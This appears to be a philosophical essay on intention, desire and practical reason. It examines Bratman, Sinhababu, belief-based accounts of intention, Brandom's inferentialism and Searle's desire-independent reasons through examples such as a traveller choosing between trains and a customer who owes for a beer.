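A plan is useful only if its parts can all succeed. Bratman therefore thinks that intentions should be consistent with one another and with the person's beliefs, which means, roughly, that she could carry out her whole plan in a world where her beliefs are true. Desires don't face this demand. Bratman can want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, knowing that he can't do both, and there is nothing wrong with him. If he *intended* to do both, he would be irrational. (His later video-game argument depends on this demand.)

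He also thinks that intentions should be *means-end coherent*. If Leila intends to take the coastal train and believes she can do so only if she intends to book a seat, she should form that intention. Intentions differ from desires here too. Tolvanen reports Myles Brand's argument that people can desire a goal without desiring the means to it, whereas someone who intends the goal also intends the means, at least once she knows what they are.

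There are two problems with explaining these demands by saying that an intention gives a person a reason to carry it out. First, suppose that Leila foolishly decides on a night bus that is slower and more expensive than either train. If her decision gave her a reason to take the bus, that reason might make a bad choice rational merely because she had made it. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*. Second, a reason can be outweighed by others, but someone who intends to catch a train, believes that she must book and doesn't intend to book is making a mistake whatever else is true.

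Equal options may be an exception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Bratman's argument does not rule out reasons that come from intentions when the act would have been rational anyway. Taking the coastal train was already sensible, so if Leila's decision gave her a small extra reason to take it, the decision would not make a bad choice look good.

In 1987 Bratman defended the demands on practical grounds, arguing that people with consistent, coherent intentions are more likely, in the long run, to get what they rationally want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with rule utilitarianism, on which people should follow the rules that do the most good overall, even when breaking one would do more good. It then raises a dilemma. If the benefits of a good habit count in favour of each act it produces, Leila has a reason to take the night bus after all. If they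 don't, Bratman is recommending a habit that sometimes leads people to act irrationally.

He later adopted a suggestion from John Broome about how to state the demand. Write I(E) for intending an end, N for believing that one must intend the means in order to achieve it, I(M) for intending the means, and R for "rationality requires that". The demand could then take either of two forms:

- Narrow scope: if I(E) and N, then R(I(M))
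- Wide scope: R(if I(E) and N, then I(M))

On the narrow version, once Leila has decided on the night bus and sees that she must buy a ticket, rationality requires her to intend to buy one. On the wide version, rationality requires only that she not intend to take the bus and believe she must buy a ticket while not intending to buy one. She can avoid this combination by intending to buy the ticket or by giving up the bus, so her bad decision gives her no reason to take the bus. Bratman also came to think that consistency and coherence are part of governing one's own life, which is valuable in itself and not only as a way of getting what one wants.

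Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny, among others, think that these special demands on intentions are a myth and that there are only reasons for and against acting. Suppose Leila decides on the coastal train and then absent-mindedly books a seat on the inland one. Bratman would say her intentions don't fit together. Raz and Kolodny could say that she has good reason to visit her sister and that she won't get there by following half of each plan. Both descriptions seem accurate, so we can't tell from her case who is right.

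The wide-scope demand also doesn't explain why Leila should stick to the coastal train. If she switched to the inland train on Tuesday morning, dropping one intention as she formed the other, her intentions would be consistent and coherent throughout. Tolvanen reports Bratman's view that once the driver has settled on Route 101, the earlier intention alone would make it irrational to turn towards Route 280. This seems too strong, because changing one's mind once looks harmless when nothing is lost by it. Someone who reopened every such choice would never book anything, but this shows only that a general tendency to stick to decisions is useful.

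### Sinhababu's reduction

Sinhababu accepts that intentions usually have the three features Bratman describes, but he thinks desires and beliefs can account for these features. On his view, an intention is a desire that is paired with a suitable belief about means and is ready to produce action, without further reasoning, when the person thinks the time has come.

Sinhababu finds conduct control the easiest to explain. Bratman's library example concerns a desire on its own, whereas Sinhababu's account pairs the desire with a belief about how to satisfy it, and everyone agrees that such pairs move people to act.

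Sinhababu splits resistance to reconsideration into two parts. The first is that people don't constantly reopen their decisions. He thinks this needs little explanation, since they don't constantly reopen their beliefs either, and he finds the exceptions more interesting. For example, Susie has decided to break up with Robert tonight, knowing exactly how he will plead and how blue his eyes are. When she sees him, she changes her mind without learning anything new. Sinhababu's explanation is that vivid sights and sounds strengthen desires. An intention is as stable as the desire it is made of, which is why a man who intends to eat three pies may give up after the first. He doubts that Bratman can explain these differences.

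The other part is that people who intend one thing rarely form an intention that conflicts with it. Sinhababu explains this by their beliefs about what they will do. Someone who believes he won't be Pope at noon can't intend to issue a papal bull at noon. Similarly, if Leila believes she will be on the coastal train on Saturday, she won't plan to be anywhere else then. Conflicting intentions do occur, as when Tim intends to stay at a film from six to eight and also to be at a restaurant at seven, but they are as rare and odd as conflicting beliefs.

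As for further reasoning, Sinhababu points out that desires direct attention. People may know enough to work out how to get into their house without a key, but not think about it until they are locked out. Leila's desire to take the coastal train makes her think about tickets. That desire and her belief that booking makes the journey more likely give her a desire to book.

Sinhababu's theory is less convincing about how Leila's intention lasts from Monday to Tuesday. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her desire to see her sister has strength 10 and that each train would raise her chance of getting there from 0 to 0.9. The force towards each train is then 9. Since the forces are equal, she intends to take a train but not yet a particular one, which seems right. On Monday a passing inclination raises the force towards the coastal train to 9.1. She would book it then if she could, but booking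 opens on Tuesday, and by then the inclination has gone. On Sinhababu's account, she intends to take the coastal train only if her desire would lead her to book it once she believed the time had come. With both forces back at 9, it wouldn't. The account therefore implies that she has lost her intention overnight, though she hasn't changed her mind.

Sinhababu accepts something like this for Tanya, who may switch between vodka and tequila several times on her way to the bar. But people who have decided on a train don't usually waver like this, even when they would have been just as happy with another.

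He might reply that Leila now believes she will take the coastal train and that this belief stops her from planning to take the other. But she believes this because she intends to take the coastal train, so if the intention has gone, so has her main evidence. Adding a slight desire not to go through the choice again would help by keeping the coastal train just ahead, and many people probably have such a desire. However, Sinhababu rejects a similar proposal by Michael Ridge, who made a desire not to deliberate further part of intention. One of Sinhababu's objections is that someone with nothing better to do may not mind deliberating more and can still have an intention. Leila, likewise, might enjoy comparing trains and still be settled on the coastal one.

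Appealing to beliefs about the future also works only for people who have them, and people can intend something without believing that it will happen. In Sinhababu's own example, a basketball player shoots from behind the halfway line just before time runs out and intends the ball to go in, though he knows it probably won't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who intends to post some bills on the way to work but knows that he is forgetful and doesn't believe that he will. It would still be irrational for him to intend something that he knew would rule out posting them. Tolvanen notes that Sinhababu doesn't say what happens when people lack the belief and end up with inconsistent intentions.

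Mele (1992), in *Springs of action*, argues that intentions motivate people in a different way from desires and beliefs. One of his examples, which Tolvanen retells, is a mother who fears open places and is more strongly motivated to miss her son's wedding than to attend it. She expects to miss it, but she is getting professional help and hasn't given up. If the wedding were today, her fear would keep her at home. Sinhababu's conditions therefore seem to imply that she intends to miss it, even though she is working to make sure she doesn't. Sinhababu might reply that she would reconsider on the day, so his last condition isn't met, but fear can keep someone at home without further thought.

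### Intention as a kind of belief

Gilbert Harman, David Velleman and Kieran Setiya connect intention with belief instead of desire. When Leila says "I'm going to take the coastal train", she seems to express an intention and a belief at once, and it would be odd for her to add "but I might not". If intentions like hers are beliefs, then to say that action comes from intentions and beliefs is just to say that it comes from beliefs, and intention is not a separate basic state.

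Only some beliefs could be intentions. Setiya and, in his later work, Harman hold that an intention is a belief about what one is doing or will do that can itself guide and motivate the action. On Velleman's early view, an intention is an expectation that makes itself come true, but it still needs the help of a general desire to know what one is doing.

Schwenkler, in *Intention as Belief*, goes further and, with Berislav Marušić, identifies an intention with a belief reached by practical reasoning, the reasoning that settles what to do. He argues that this explains why people plan around their intentions, as Leila does with her sandwiches. It makes sense to book a hotel in one city rather than another only if one believes that one will be there. The view also explains why Leila shouldn't intend to take both trains, since she would then have beliefs that can't all be true. And if she believes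 that she will take the coastal train and that she can't do so without booking, she should conclude that she will book.

The forgetful man is a problem here too, because he intends to post the bills but doesn't believe that he will. One response is that he only intends to try, though he may not even believe that he will remember to. Setiya suggests that forming an intention need only make a person more confident that she will act than she would otherwise be. Schwenkler says that many intentions have unspoken conditions, so someone who intends to speak at a conference believes only that he will speak if the airlines are running and his child isn't ill. Davidson had already objected that such conditions are endless, and that we learn almost nothing about what a person believes from "I'll do it if nothing prevents me".

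When Leila picks, she also has no more evidence that she will take the coastal train than that she will take the inland one. Paul Grice complained that if a decision is a belief, it is "a case of licensed wishful thinking". Harman and Velleman reply that she has good evidence as soon as she has decided, since she knows that her decision will lead her to take that train. Their critics answer that the same reasoning would allow someone to believe without evidence that she can leap a chasm, as long as believing it would make it true.

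Davidson thought the strongest objection was that reasons for intending to do something usually differ from reasons for believing that one will do it. A sailor who sees a squall coming has a good reason to shorten sail, because otherwise the boat may capsize. But the squall is evidence that he will shorten sail only if we add something about what he notices and wants. Schwenkler can reply that practical reasoning is a special way of reaching a belief, but he would then be conceding that the reasons for intentions differ in kind from the reasons for most beliefs. Bratman adds that if people had a general tendency to make their expectations come true, as Velleman thinks, someone who expected to trip on the next step would be motivated to trip.

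These objections don't refute every version of the view. Setiya, for instance, can avoid the problem about tripping by saying that only some beliefs can motivate. But then Leila's belief that she will be on the coastal train must lead her to book a ticket and get on the train, which an ordinary prediction doesn't do.

### How much of the irreducibility claim survives

Leila's case supports a modest version of the irreducibility claim. Her intention to take the coastal train isn't her desire to take it, since she wants to take the inland one just as much, and it isn't a judgement that the coastal train is better. A second traveller could value the two trains just as Leila does and believe the same things about them, but pick the inland one. The two travellers would then intend different things, so their intentions don't follow from their values and beliefs about the trains.

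The case doesn't show the stronger claim that no combination of desires and beliefs could ever amount to an intention. After they pick, the two women also have different beliefs about where they will be on Saturday, and perhaps different small desires, and someone may yet use these to build a better reduction than Sinhababu's. Bratman doesn't rest his case on the stronger claim either. According to Tolvanen, his main complaint is that we learn more about planning creatures like ourselves by treating intentions as states in their own right than by trying to reduce them. Any successful reduction would have to include something that plays the role Bratman gives to intentions, keeping Leila to the coastal train while she still likes the other just as much.

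## A bank employee's necktie, and wants and duties explained through intentions

Daniel works at a bank. One wet morning he puts on a necktie, opens his umbrella on the way to the station, and decides not to pass on a story about a colleague. His reasoning could follow three examples from Brandom:

- Only my umbrella will keep me dry, so I shall open it.
- I work at a bank and am on my way there, so I shall wear a necktie.
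- Repeating this gossip would hurt someone and do no good, so I shall not repeat it.

Each example goes from a belief to an intention without mentioning a want or a duty. Brandom thinks the examples are complete, though most philosophers would say they leave something out, such as Daniel's desire to stay dry or the bank's rule about neckties. On his view, people use words like "want" and "ought" to state which steps from belief to intention they accept. If he is right, we can explain wants and duties through beliefs and intentions, as the priority claim requires. Leila's choice of train doesn't bear on this claim, because that example concerns whether an intention is more than a desire and takes for granted what a desire is.

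### Two kinds of commitment

Brandom treats beliefs and intentions as two kinds of commitment. If Daniel believes that it is raining, he is committed to that being true. If he intends to open his umbrella, he is committed to making it true that the umbrella is open. Either kind requires further commitments and rules out others, as Leila's intention to take the coastal train did. Brandom compares conversation to a game in which the players keep score of one another's commitments. They can also ask for reasons, and a person with good enough reasons is *entitled* to the commitment.

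Brandom uses "commitment" to mean something more like a claim than a promise. Daniel doesn't owe it to anyone to open the umbrella, as he would if he had promised to, and he can drop the intention whenever he changes his mind. But while he has the intention, it affects what else he should intend and believe.

People can have beliefs without good reasons for them, and Brandom thinks they can also act intentionally without having a reason. He therefore rejects Davidson's claim that anyone who acts with an intention acts for a reason. For Brandom, Daniel acts *intentionally* if he acts on a commitment to do something, and he acts *with* reasons if he is also entitled to that commitment. He acts *for* reasons only if good reasoning caused him to take on the commitment, so Brandom agrees with Davidson that reasons can be causes.

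Brandom explains how a commitment can move someone's hand by comparing action with perception. When Daniel sees a red light, the light causes him to believe it is red, and he doesn't infer this from anything else. In action, the commitment comes first and causes a change in the world. A person who has learned the colours reliably forms the right beliefs about red things, and a competent agent reliably does what they intend. Brandom thinks the second ability is no more mysterious than the first.

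Starting from intentions also avoids a circle that Brandom finds in Davidson's later theory. Davidson explained an intention as a judgement that an act is desirable, but he did not explain what "desirable" means. Brandom wants to explain such words through intentions, so he can't use them to say what an intention is.

### Whether a premise is missing

A follower of Davidson would say that all three of Daniel's inferences are *enthymemes*, or arguments with an unstated premise. The missing premises might be "I want to stay dry", "Bank employees are obliged to wear neckties" and "It is wrong to harm anyone to no purpose". Each would supply the pro-attitude that Davidson's primary reasons require.

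Brandom replies by looking at how people reason about facts. From "It is raining" they conclude that the streets will be wet. This inference is good because of what "rain", "streets" and "wet" mean, and people with no word for "if" could make it. Adding the premise "If it is raining, the streets will be wet" would make the argument valid by its form alone, but the inference is good without it. Following the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, Brandom calls such inferences *materially* good. Nor can every step depend on an added premise. Daniel would still have to get from "It is raining" and the "if" premise to the conclusion, and if that step needed a further premise, he would never finish.

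Brandom adds that we can define formally valid inferences in terms of materially good ones. An inference is good because of its logical form if it is materially good and stays good however we replace its non-logical words. He sees no way to define materially good inferences in terms of formally valid ones.

Someone might object that the umbrella inference has a hidden premise, a desire to stay dry, because it fails for a person who wants to get wet. Brandom's example is Gene Kelly, who wants to sing and dance in the rain. If we add "I want to get wet" as a premise, the conclusion that I shall open my umbrella no longer follows.

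That would follow only if adding a premise could never spoil a good inference. Reasoning of this kind is *monotonic*, and proofs in mathematics are an example. Everyday reasoning isn't like this, as Brandom shows by describing a dry, well-made match:

- If I strike the match, it will light.
- If I strike it in a very strong electromagnetic field, it won't light.
- If the match is also inside a Faraday cage, which shields it from the field, it will light after all.
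- If there is also no oxygen in the room, it won't light.

Brandom takes "other things being equal" as a warning that further facts could spoil an inference, not as shorthand for premises we could write out if we had the time. People who expect a match to light don't have a hidden premise about Faraday cages, and nobody can list in advance everything that might interfere. Without such a list, a hidden premise that nothing will interfere means only that the match will light unless for some reason it doesn't.

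Wanting to get wet spoils the umbrella inference in much the same way as the electromagnetic field spoils the inference about the match, but it doesn't follow that a desire to stay dry was there before. *What Do Expressions of Preference Express?* (Brandom 2011) makes a similar point about duties. (The date may mislead, since the essay describes the 1998 paper as forthcoming.) An employee who wants the bank to sack her may have a good reason not to wear a necktie, but this doesn't show that her colleagues have a reason to wear one only because they want to keep their jobs.

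Brandom's reply to the Gene Kelly objection seems right, but a Humean has a better example. Suppose Priya is walking beside Daniel and doesn't care whether she gets wet. She has no contrary desire to interfere with the inference, yet the fact that only an umbrella will keep her dry gives her no reason to open one. This seems to be because she has no desire to stay dry.

Brandom can answer that the umbrella inference is good for Daniel but not for Priya, and that this is exactly what we mean when we say Daniel wants to stay dry and Priya doesn't. This answer relies on his account of what "want" means. The match example shows only that contrary desires can spoil an inference, so it doesn't support that account.

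In the version of the paper that became a chapter of his book *Articulating Reasons*, Brandom goes further. He is inclined to think that anyone who treats rational choice theory as a complete theory of reasons relies on a mistaken philosophy of logic. This may be true of people who argue from examples like the Gene Kelly one. But Petersson's project of explaining and predicting actions doesn't depend on what counts as a premise.

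### What "want", "obliged" and "ought" state

People without the word "if" can treat the inference from rain to wet streets as good. The word lets them *say* that it is good, and someone else can then disagree. Brandom thinks "want", "obliged" and "ought" do the same for inferences from beliefs to intentions. Speakers use each word to state that they accept a pattern of inferences, and the patterns differ in whom they cover.

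Someone who accepts the umbrella inference for Daniel will accept others like it for him. If only the awning will keep him dry, he should stand under it, and if only staying in the car will, he should stay in the car. "Daniel wants to stay dry" means that all inferences of this pattern are good inferences for Daniel, but it leaves open whether any of them are good for Priya.

The necktie inference is good for anyone who works at the bank, whatever they want. It also doesn't come with a range of different means to one end. A bank employee probably shouldn't wear a clown costume to work and should comb his hair, but Brandom attributes these to other norms that come with the job. Canale (2025), in *Inferential Authority in Practical Reasoning*, retells the example as if the sentence about neckties supported all three conclusions, but Brandom didn't write that.

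Daniel's reason to wear a necktie depends on whether he is an employee, not on whether he thinks he is. Suppose his job started this morning but the letter telling him so is still in the post. In one sense he already has a reason to wear one, though he isn't in a position to know it.

The gossip inference is good for everyone, regardless of what they want or where they work. Brandom offers the three patterns as examples and doesn't claim they are the only ones.

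Brandom sees no reason to expect in advance that all reasons will fit one pattern, and he thinks that Humeans and Kantians each try to force them into one. Humeans model every reason on the umbrella example. They would say that even if Daniel knows that he works at a bank and that bank employees are obliged to wear neckties, he has a complete reason to wear one only if he also wants to meet his obligations, or at least to keep his job. Kantians, who follow the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant, model every reason on the gossip inference. As Brandom describes them, they hold that a desire can give Daniel a reason only if he also acknowledges an obligation or commitment that goes with it.

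A Humean might insist that the necktie rule is itself a kind of preference. Brandom replies that the two work differently in reasoning. Daniel's preference for staying dry gives a reason only to Daniel, whereas the rule gives one to everybody at the bank. If we use "preference" for both, it no longer means what economists mean by it. This is a good reply to someone who says that the rule *is* a preference, but not to someone who says that it motivates Daniel only because he also prefers to follow it. Brandom accepts that the second dispute is real but thinks it can't be settled until we know what a preference is.

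### Preferences as commitments to choose

His essay on preference tries to answer that question. It begins with David Gauthier, a philosopher who built a theory of morality on rational choice. Many economists define people's preferences by what they choose. Gauthier thought that people also express preferences in what they say, and that these can differ from the preferences their choices show.

Defining preferences by choices, as economists do, makes some kinds of irrationality hard to explain. Suppose a smoker says that on balance she prefers not to smoke, then lights a cigarette. If her choices define her preferences, she prefers smoking, and we can't describe her as acting against her preference. Or suppose someone chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. By the economists' definition, he has no preferences among the three, and having no preferences isn't irrational.

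But if a stated preference doesn't have to match what the person chooses, it's unclear what it states. Brandom's answer is that the speaker takes on a commitment to choose in a certain way. If Daniel says that he prefers Bach to Brahms, he commits himself to choosing Bach when he can have only one of them, other things being equal. Brandom spells out a preference for A over B roughly like this:

If getting A requires X, getting B requires Y, and I can't do both X and Y, then I shall do X, unless other commitments compete.

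X and Y can be any actions, so this is a pattern, not a single inference. A desire for something is then a preference for having it over not having it. The smoker has committed herself to a pattern of choice she isn't disposed to follow, just as people can make promises they aren't disposed to keep. The man with circular preferences has commitments he can't all meet. Brandom compares such people to someone who has promised to be both at the airport and at his son's rowing practice at ten.

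This gives the priority claim a definition of wanting in terms of commitments to act, which is what Brandom takes intentions to be. But the definition covers only preferences that people can put into words. Brandom also accepts *behavioural preferences*, which are dispositions to choose one thing over another. A person may have one without being able to say so, and Brandom doesn't explain them through intentions.

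### Cravings and the strength of wants

Suppose Daniel has given up smoking. At breakfast he barely thinks about cigarettes, but by evening he badly wants one. He hasn't changed his mind about which inferences are good, so the patterns of inference he endorses don't seem to explain the change.

Brandom says little about the strength of wants. He notes that desires compete and thinks he can account for this because adding premises can turn a good practical inference into a bad one. That shows which desire prevailed but not how strong either was.

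Brandom's account can allow wants to differ in strength, because he could measure a want's strength by what it takes to spoil the inference. Suppose Daniel notices on his way to work that he has left his umbrella at home. He would go back if it took five minutes but not if it took twenty. Priya doesn't care about getting wet, so she wouldn't go back at all. We could make the scale finer by asking whether Daniel would still go back if there were only a one in ten chance of rain. Decision theorists work out utilities from people's preferences among gambles in a similar way.

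It is harder for Brandom to explain why a want gets stronger. Sinhababu can say that the smell of smoke strengthens Daniel's desire, which then pushes him harder towards lighting a cigarette. Brandom can call this push a behavioural preference, but then he relies on a kind of want that he hasn't explained through intentions. The feeling of wanting is less of a problem, since the belief-desire model doesn't require one either.

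### Animals and infants

A hungry dog wants food, but it doesn't make claims or give reasons. *The structure of desire and recognition* (Brandom, 2007), an interpretation of the nineteenth-century philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, describes animal desire as having three parts, which for the dog are hunger, eating and food. Hunger leads the dog to treat some things as food by eating them, but only what relieves its hunger really is food. If the dog swallows a piece of plastic, it has treated something as food that isn't, and it may learn to leave plastic alone.

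Brandom contrasts this with iron, which in a very thin sense sorts its surroundings into two kinds by rusting in some and not in others. But iron has no desire that the results could satisfy or disappoint. He also uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a rat trained to take three steps to a bar and push it down, for which it sometimes gets a treat. If the rat is now put six steps away, we expect it to walk all the way to the bar, not to take three steps and paw at the air. Brandom says this is because the rat's desire directs it at the bar through its expectations about what pushing will bring.

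That is close to a belief-desire explanation, with hunger as the desire and the expectation as a simple belief. It doesn't involve commitments, and Brandom presents this kind of awareness as something from which thinking with concepts could develop. On his own account, at least one kind of desire comes before the commitments he identifies with intentions, so the priority claim can't be true of every want.

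Brandom could limit the claim to the wants of people who give and ask for reasons, his subject in the 1998 paper. But a baby of eight months reaches for her milk, and two years later she says "I want milk". It would be strange if she had acquired a completely new kind of state that happened to have the same name. It is more natural to think that she has learned to say what she wants, and that other people can now hold her to it.

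Brandom says that when things go right, the wants people state match the wants that show in their behaviour. Things go right when people acknowledge the commitments implicit in their choices and keep the ones they acknowledge. This can't connect the child's request with her earlier reaching, because a baby who can't yet acknowledge a commitment can't succeed or fail in this way. A Humean can say that the child had the same desire all along and later learned to talk about it.

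### Whether endorsing is wanting under another name

The obvious explanation of why Daniel accepts inferences that lead to his staying dry, and rejects ones that lead to his getting wet, is that he wants to stay dry. Brandom can't give this explanation, because on his view wanting to stay dry *is* accepting those inferences.

He can say that people just find themselves with some commitments. In his essay on preference, he points out that rational choice theorists don't ask for reasons behind people's basic preferences either. That is fair, since every explanation has to stop somewhere, but this one seems to stop too early. Daniel accepts the umbrella inference because he dislikes cold water running down his neck, and a dog can have the same dislike without ever having accepted an inference.

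A Humean may also ask why accepting an inference leads Daniel to open the umbrella. Brandom answers that a properly trained agent is disposed to act on the commitments they acknowledge. The Humean can call this disposition a desire to do what one is committed to doing, and that is correct in the broad sense of "want".

But this isn't the desire that Humeans thought was missing. They said that Daniel needed a desire to stay dry in one case and a desire to keep his job in another. The disposition to act on his commitments is the same in both cases and doesn't favour one action over another. Reasoning about facts seems to need a similar disposition. If Daniel believes that it is raining and that rain wets the streets, he comes to believe that the streets are wet, and few people would say that he also needs a desire to follow his own reasoning. So Brandom can explain how an accepted inference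 leads to action without adding a separate desire each time. (Philosophers also disagree about whether anyone ever acts without any want at all.)

Duties raise a different problem, because Brandom explains what people do when they *say* that bank employees are obliged to wear neckties, while the priority claim is about what the duty itself is. If the bank dropped its rule last night and nobody has heard, everyone still accepts the inference from working at the bank to wearing a necktie, but employees no longer have a duty to wear one. Babies and dogs are less of a difficulty for duties, because only someone who understands a rule can wear a necktie *because* the rule requires it.

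Brandom could say that people would stop accepting the inference if they knew. The duty would then depend on which inferences it is *correct* to accept, and "correct" is a normative word that also needs explaining. Canale raises a related worry about Brandom's view of language. If the people who apply a rule also make it, it's hard to see how the rule can bind them. Canale points out that the problem has an answer in courts, because judges work under institutional rules they didn't make. A bank's dress code may bind its staff in a similar way, but the explanation would then have to include the manager's authority to make and drop rules as well as Daniel's beliefs and intentions.

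### White's objections

White (2003), in *Brandom on practical reason*, argues that Brandom is wrong about what words like "want" do. White objects that these words have the wrong grammar for the role Brandom gives them, and that other words already fill that role. He also thinks that Brandom draws an implausible distinction between what follows from a desire and what follows from an intention, and that Brandom distorts the meaning of conditional statements.

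Grammar might be a problem for Brandom. "If it is raining, the streets will be wet" contains both the premise and the conclusion of the inference it endorses, but "I want to stay dry" doesn't mention opening an umbrella. Brandom can reply that the second sentence endorses a whole pattern of inferences and so can't mention every action the pattern covers.

The objection about desires and intentions is harder to answer. If Daniel *intends* to stay dry and believes that only his umbrella will keep him dry, his intention seems to be a premise for concluding that he should open it. If he *wants* to stay dry, Brandom says that the want isn't a premise, and that in stating it Daniel only says that the inference is good. Yet Daniel seems to reason much the same way in both cases. Brandom could say that a stated want can also serve as a premise, as an "if" sentence can, even though the inference doesn't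 need it.

Conditionals are a problem for explaining wants through intentions, because someone can reason from the fact that they want something. Suppose Daniel thinks, "If I want a drink at nine in the morning, I shall see a doctor." He is treating the want as a symptom, and isn't endorsing any inference that leads to his having a drink. He seems to use "want" for a state he could be in regardless of which inferences he accepts.

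White instead lets "if" and other logical words state which practical inferences are good, as they already do for inferences about facts. In his dissertation, *Inferentialism and Practical Reason* (2002), he still explains desires in terms of intentions, rather than the other way around as Humeans do. He treats reasoning from facts and reasoning from practical attitudes as equally basic. Someone could therefore reject Brandom's account of the word "want" and accept the priority claim. They would still have to say what a hungry dog's desire is, and they could explain it through intentions only if dogs have intentions.

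## An unwelcome bar bill, and acting from duty without wanting to

Ben orders a beer in a bar and drinks it. When the waiter brings the bill, Ben says he has looked through all his desires and can't find a desire to pay. John Searle describes a customer like this in *Rationality in Action* (2001). Searle thinks the customer has a reason to pay anyway, because he gave himself one when he ordered the beer and drank it.

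Searle argues against the view that all of a person's reasons depend on what he already wants. Bernard Williams gave a well-known version of this view in *Internal and external reasons*, which ties a person's reasons to that person's "subjective motivational set". The set includes loyalties and projects as well as cravings. But if paying would serve nothing in Ben's set, on this view he has no reason to pay.

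According to the lecture notes *Searle, Chapter One, The Classical Model & Its Weaknesses*, Searle answers that knowing the facts can be enough. Ben knows that he ordered a beer and drank it, and this gives him a compelling reason to pay, whatever he now wants. Searle calls this a *desire-independent reason*. It resembles the bank employee's reason to wear a necktie, except that Ben deliberately created it himself.

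A desire may still play a part, but it comes later. Tuomela (2002), in *Rationality in Action*, a review of Searle's book, gives the example of a promise. Recognizing that she has promised to do something leads a person to want to do it. Her desire is based on the promise, so her reason to act does not depend on that desire. Likewise, Ben might come to want to pay once he thinks about what he ordered.

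Searle therefore claims that Ben has a reason to pay that doesn't depend on his desires. He also claims that recognizing this reason can move Ben to pay without any earlier desire. The equal-standing claim, that a duty can form an intention without help from a separate want, depends on this second claim. Someone could accept the first and still think that the reason will move Ben only if he already cares about paying his debts.

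### Whether ordering a beer creates a reason

Williams could say that almost every real customer cares about something that counts in favour of paying, such as being honest or being welcome in the bar next week. If a customer cared about nothing like that, Williams would deny that he had a reason to pay, though we could still call him selfish or dishonest. Searle finds this absurd, and many people will agree. But they may only be thinking that the bar has a right to the money, and Williams can accept that while denying that this right is enough to give Ben a reason to pay.

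Searle's model for a reason that people create themselves is a promise. In a famous article of 1964, he tried to derive a statement about what someone ought to do from a statement about what he has said. Tsohatzidis (2020), in *Searle's derivation of promissory obligation*, sets out the steps:

- Tom promised to give Mary five dollars.
- So Tom undertook an obligation to give Mary five dollars.
- So Tom has an obligation to give Mary five dollars.
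- So, as far as that obligation goes, Tom ought to give Mary five dollars.

Searle thinks each line follows from the one before because of what the words mean, and Tom's wants don't appear in any of them. He also thinks nearly every use of language creates reasons in this way. For example, someone who asserts something takes on an obligation to give evidence for it if challenged.

Tsohatzidis argues that some promises create no obligation, so the conclusion doesn't follow from the first line. Searle could say that a hired killer who has promised to shoot someone has an obligation to do so, which his other obligations far outweigh. It seems more natural to say that he has no such obligation. But Ben's case requires only that an ordinary order for a beer creates an obligation, not that every promise does.

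Kaufmann (2005), in *Self-in-a-Vat*, objects that Searle's theory is too individualistic, and argues that reasons for acting belong to a "we" before they belong to an "I". This seems partly right about the bar. Ben can eat free peanuts from the counter without owing anything. He owes money for the beer because of a practice that he didn't invent and can't change on his own, so he isn't the only source of his reason to pay. But a reason that depends on other people's practices can still be independent of Ben's desires.

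### Whether Ben must have wanted to pay

Suppose Ben sighs and pays. A Humean can say that he must have wanted to, or he would have kept his money. In the broad sense of "want", this is true. Davidson's pro-attitudes even include regarding an act as obligatory. Searle complains that this blurs the difference between what people want to do and what they have to do whether they want to or not.

G. F. Schueler's book *Desire* (1995) develops this complaint into a dilemma. In the broad sense of "want", Ben wanted to pay by definition, so we learn nothing about what moved him. In the narrow sense, which is what Ben was looking for when the bill came, the Humean claim is informative but false. Schueler suspects that Humeans rely on the broad sense to make their claim look obvious and on the narrow sense to make it interesting. *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation*, a book chapter, adds that if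 acting proves by definition that a person had the desire, then failing to find it, however carefully one looks, can't count against the claim.

Thomas Nagel, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), accepts that there is a desire whenever someone acts for a reason, but denies that the desire always explains the action. Some desires, such as hunger, come over us. We arrive at others by thinking, as when a hungry person finds nothing in the fridge and then wants to go shopping. *Nagel's Internalism* illustrates his point with a student who takes the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. She took it because she wanted to go to law school and believed the test was the way in. Once we know that, her desire to take the test adds nothing to the explanation.

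A Humean can accept all this, because the explanations still end with a desire to eat or to go to law school. Nagel's more controversial claim is that an explanation need not end with a desire. He thinks, for example, that someone can want to save for her old age because she sees that she will need the money then, without any present desire that explains why she cares. In the same way, Ben might want to pay because he sees that he owes the money. So even if everyone who pays wants to pay, the desire may have come from recognizing the duty. But Nagel's argument leaves open whether this ever happens.

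### Duty as a kind of aversion

Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, holds that reasoning can give someone a new desire only if it starts from a desire the person already has. On this view, thinking about what he ordered could make Ben want to pay only if he already wanted something else, such as to avoid cheating people.

Sinhababu tries to escape Schueler's dilemma by saying more about what desires do. Besides moving people to act, a desire directs their attention and grows stronger with vivid sights and images, as in his account of intention. It also makes them pleased when what they desire becomes more likely and displeased when it becomes less likely. These effects don't follow from merely being moved to act, so his claim that every action involves a desire could turn out to be false.

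He also divides desires into two kinds. People with a positive desire, such as a desire for a delicious meal, feel delighted when they expect to get what they want and disappointed when they don't. People with an aversion, such as an aversion to missing a flight, feel relieved or anxious instead. Sinhababu thinks that people who act from a feeling of obligation do so because they are averse to leaving their obligations unfulfilled. This would explain how Ben can pay and yet honestly say that he doesn't want to, since he is looking for a positive desire when an aversion is moving him.

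Sinhababu's main example is a teacher who has promised to return his students' papers tomorrow. As he sits down to grade them, friends stop by on their way to a party. In one version he is tempted to go. The party seems exciting and missing it would disappoint him, while handing back the papers would be only mildly satisfying. But the thought of facing his students without them makes him anxious. A positive desire for the party and an aversion to breaking his promise would produce just these feelings.

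In another version, the teacher never seriously considers going to the party. He is sorry to miss it, but he feels that he simply has to grade. His motivation to grade also feels less intense than his desire to go, so it may seem odd that he stays at his desk. Sinhababu answers that a strong desire can be calm. Obligation is abstract and brings few images to mind, and a reliable teacher doesn't spend time picturing himself letting his students down.

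He compares this with an offer of $100 to jump out of a fourth-story window. He would turn it down without imagining the fall, so his desire to stay alive would decide the matter calmly. But he would have to think seriously if a billionaire offered to give $100 million to Doctors Without Borders in return for the jump. He would then imagine hitting the ground, and his aversion to dying would become violent. The sense of having no choice isn't unique to duty either. Someone who has paid for a Thursday flight to visit friends, and then hears about a party at home on Friday, may feel he simply can't go to the party.

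Sinhababu argues that his explanation is simpler than its rivals. Every theory needs aversions to explain why a person surrounded by bees feels anxious and moves away. Humeans can also use aversions to explain acting from duty, whereas their opponents must add beliefs that can motivate people or create new desires on their own.

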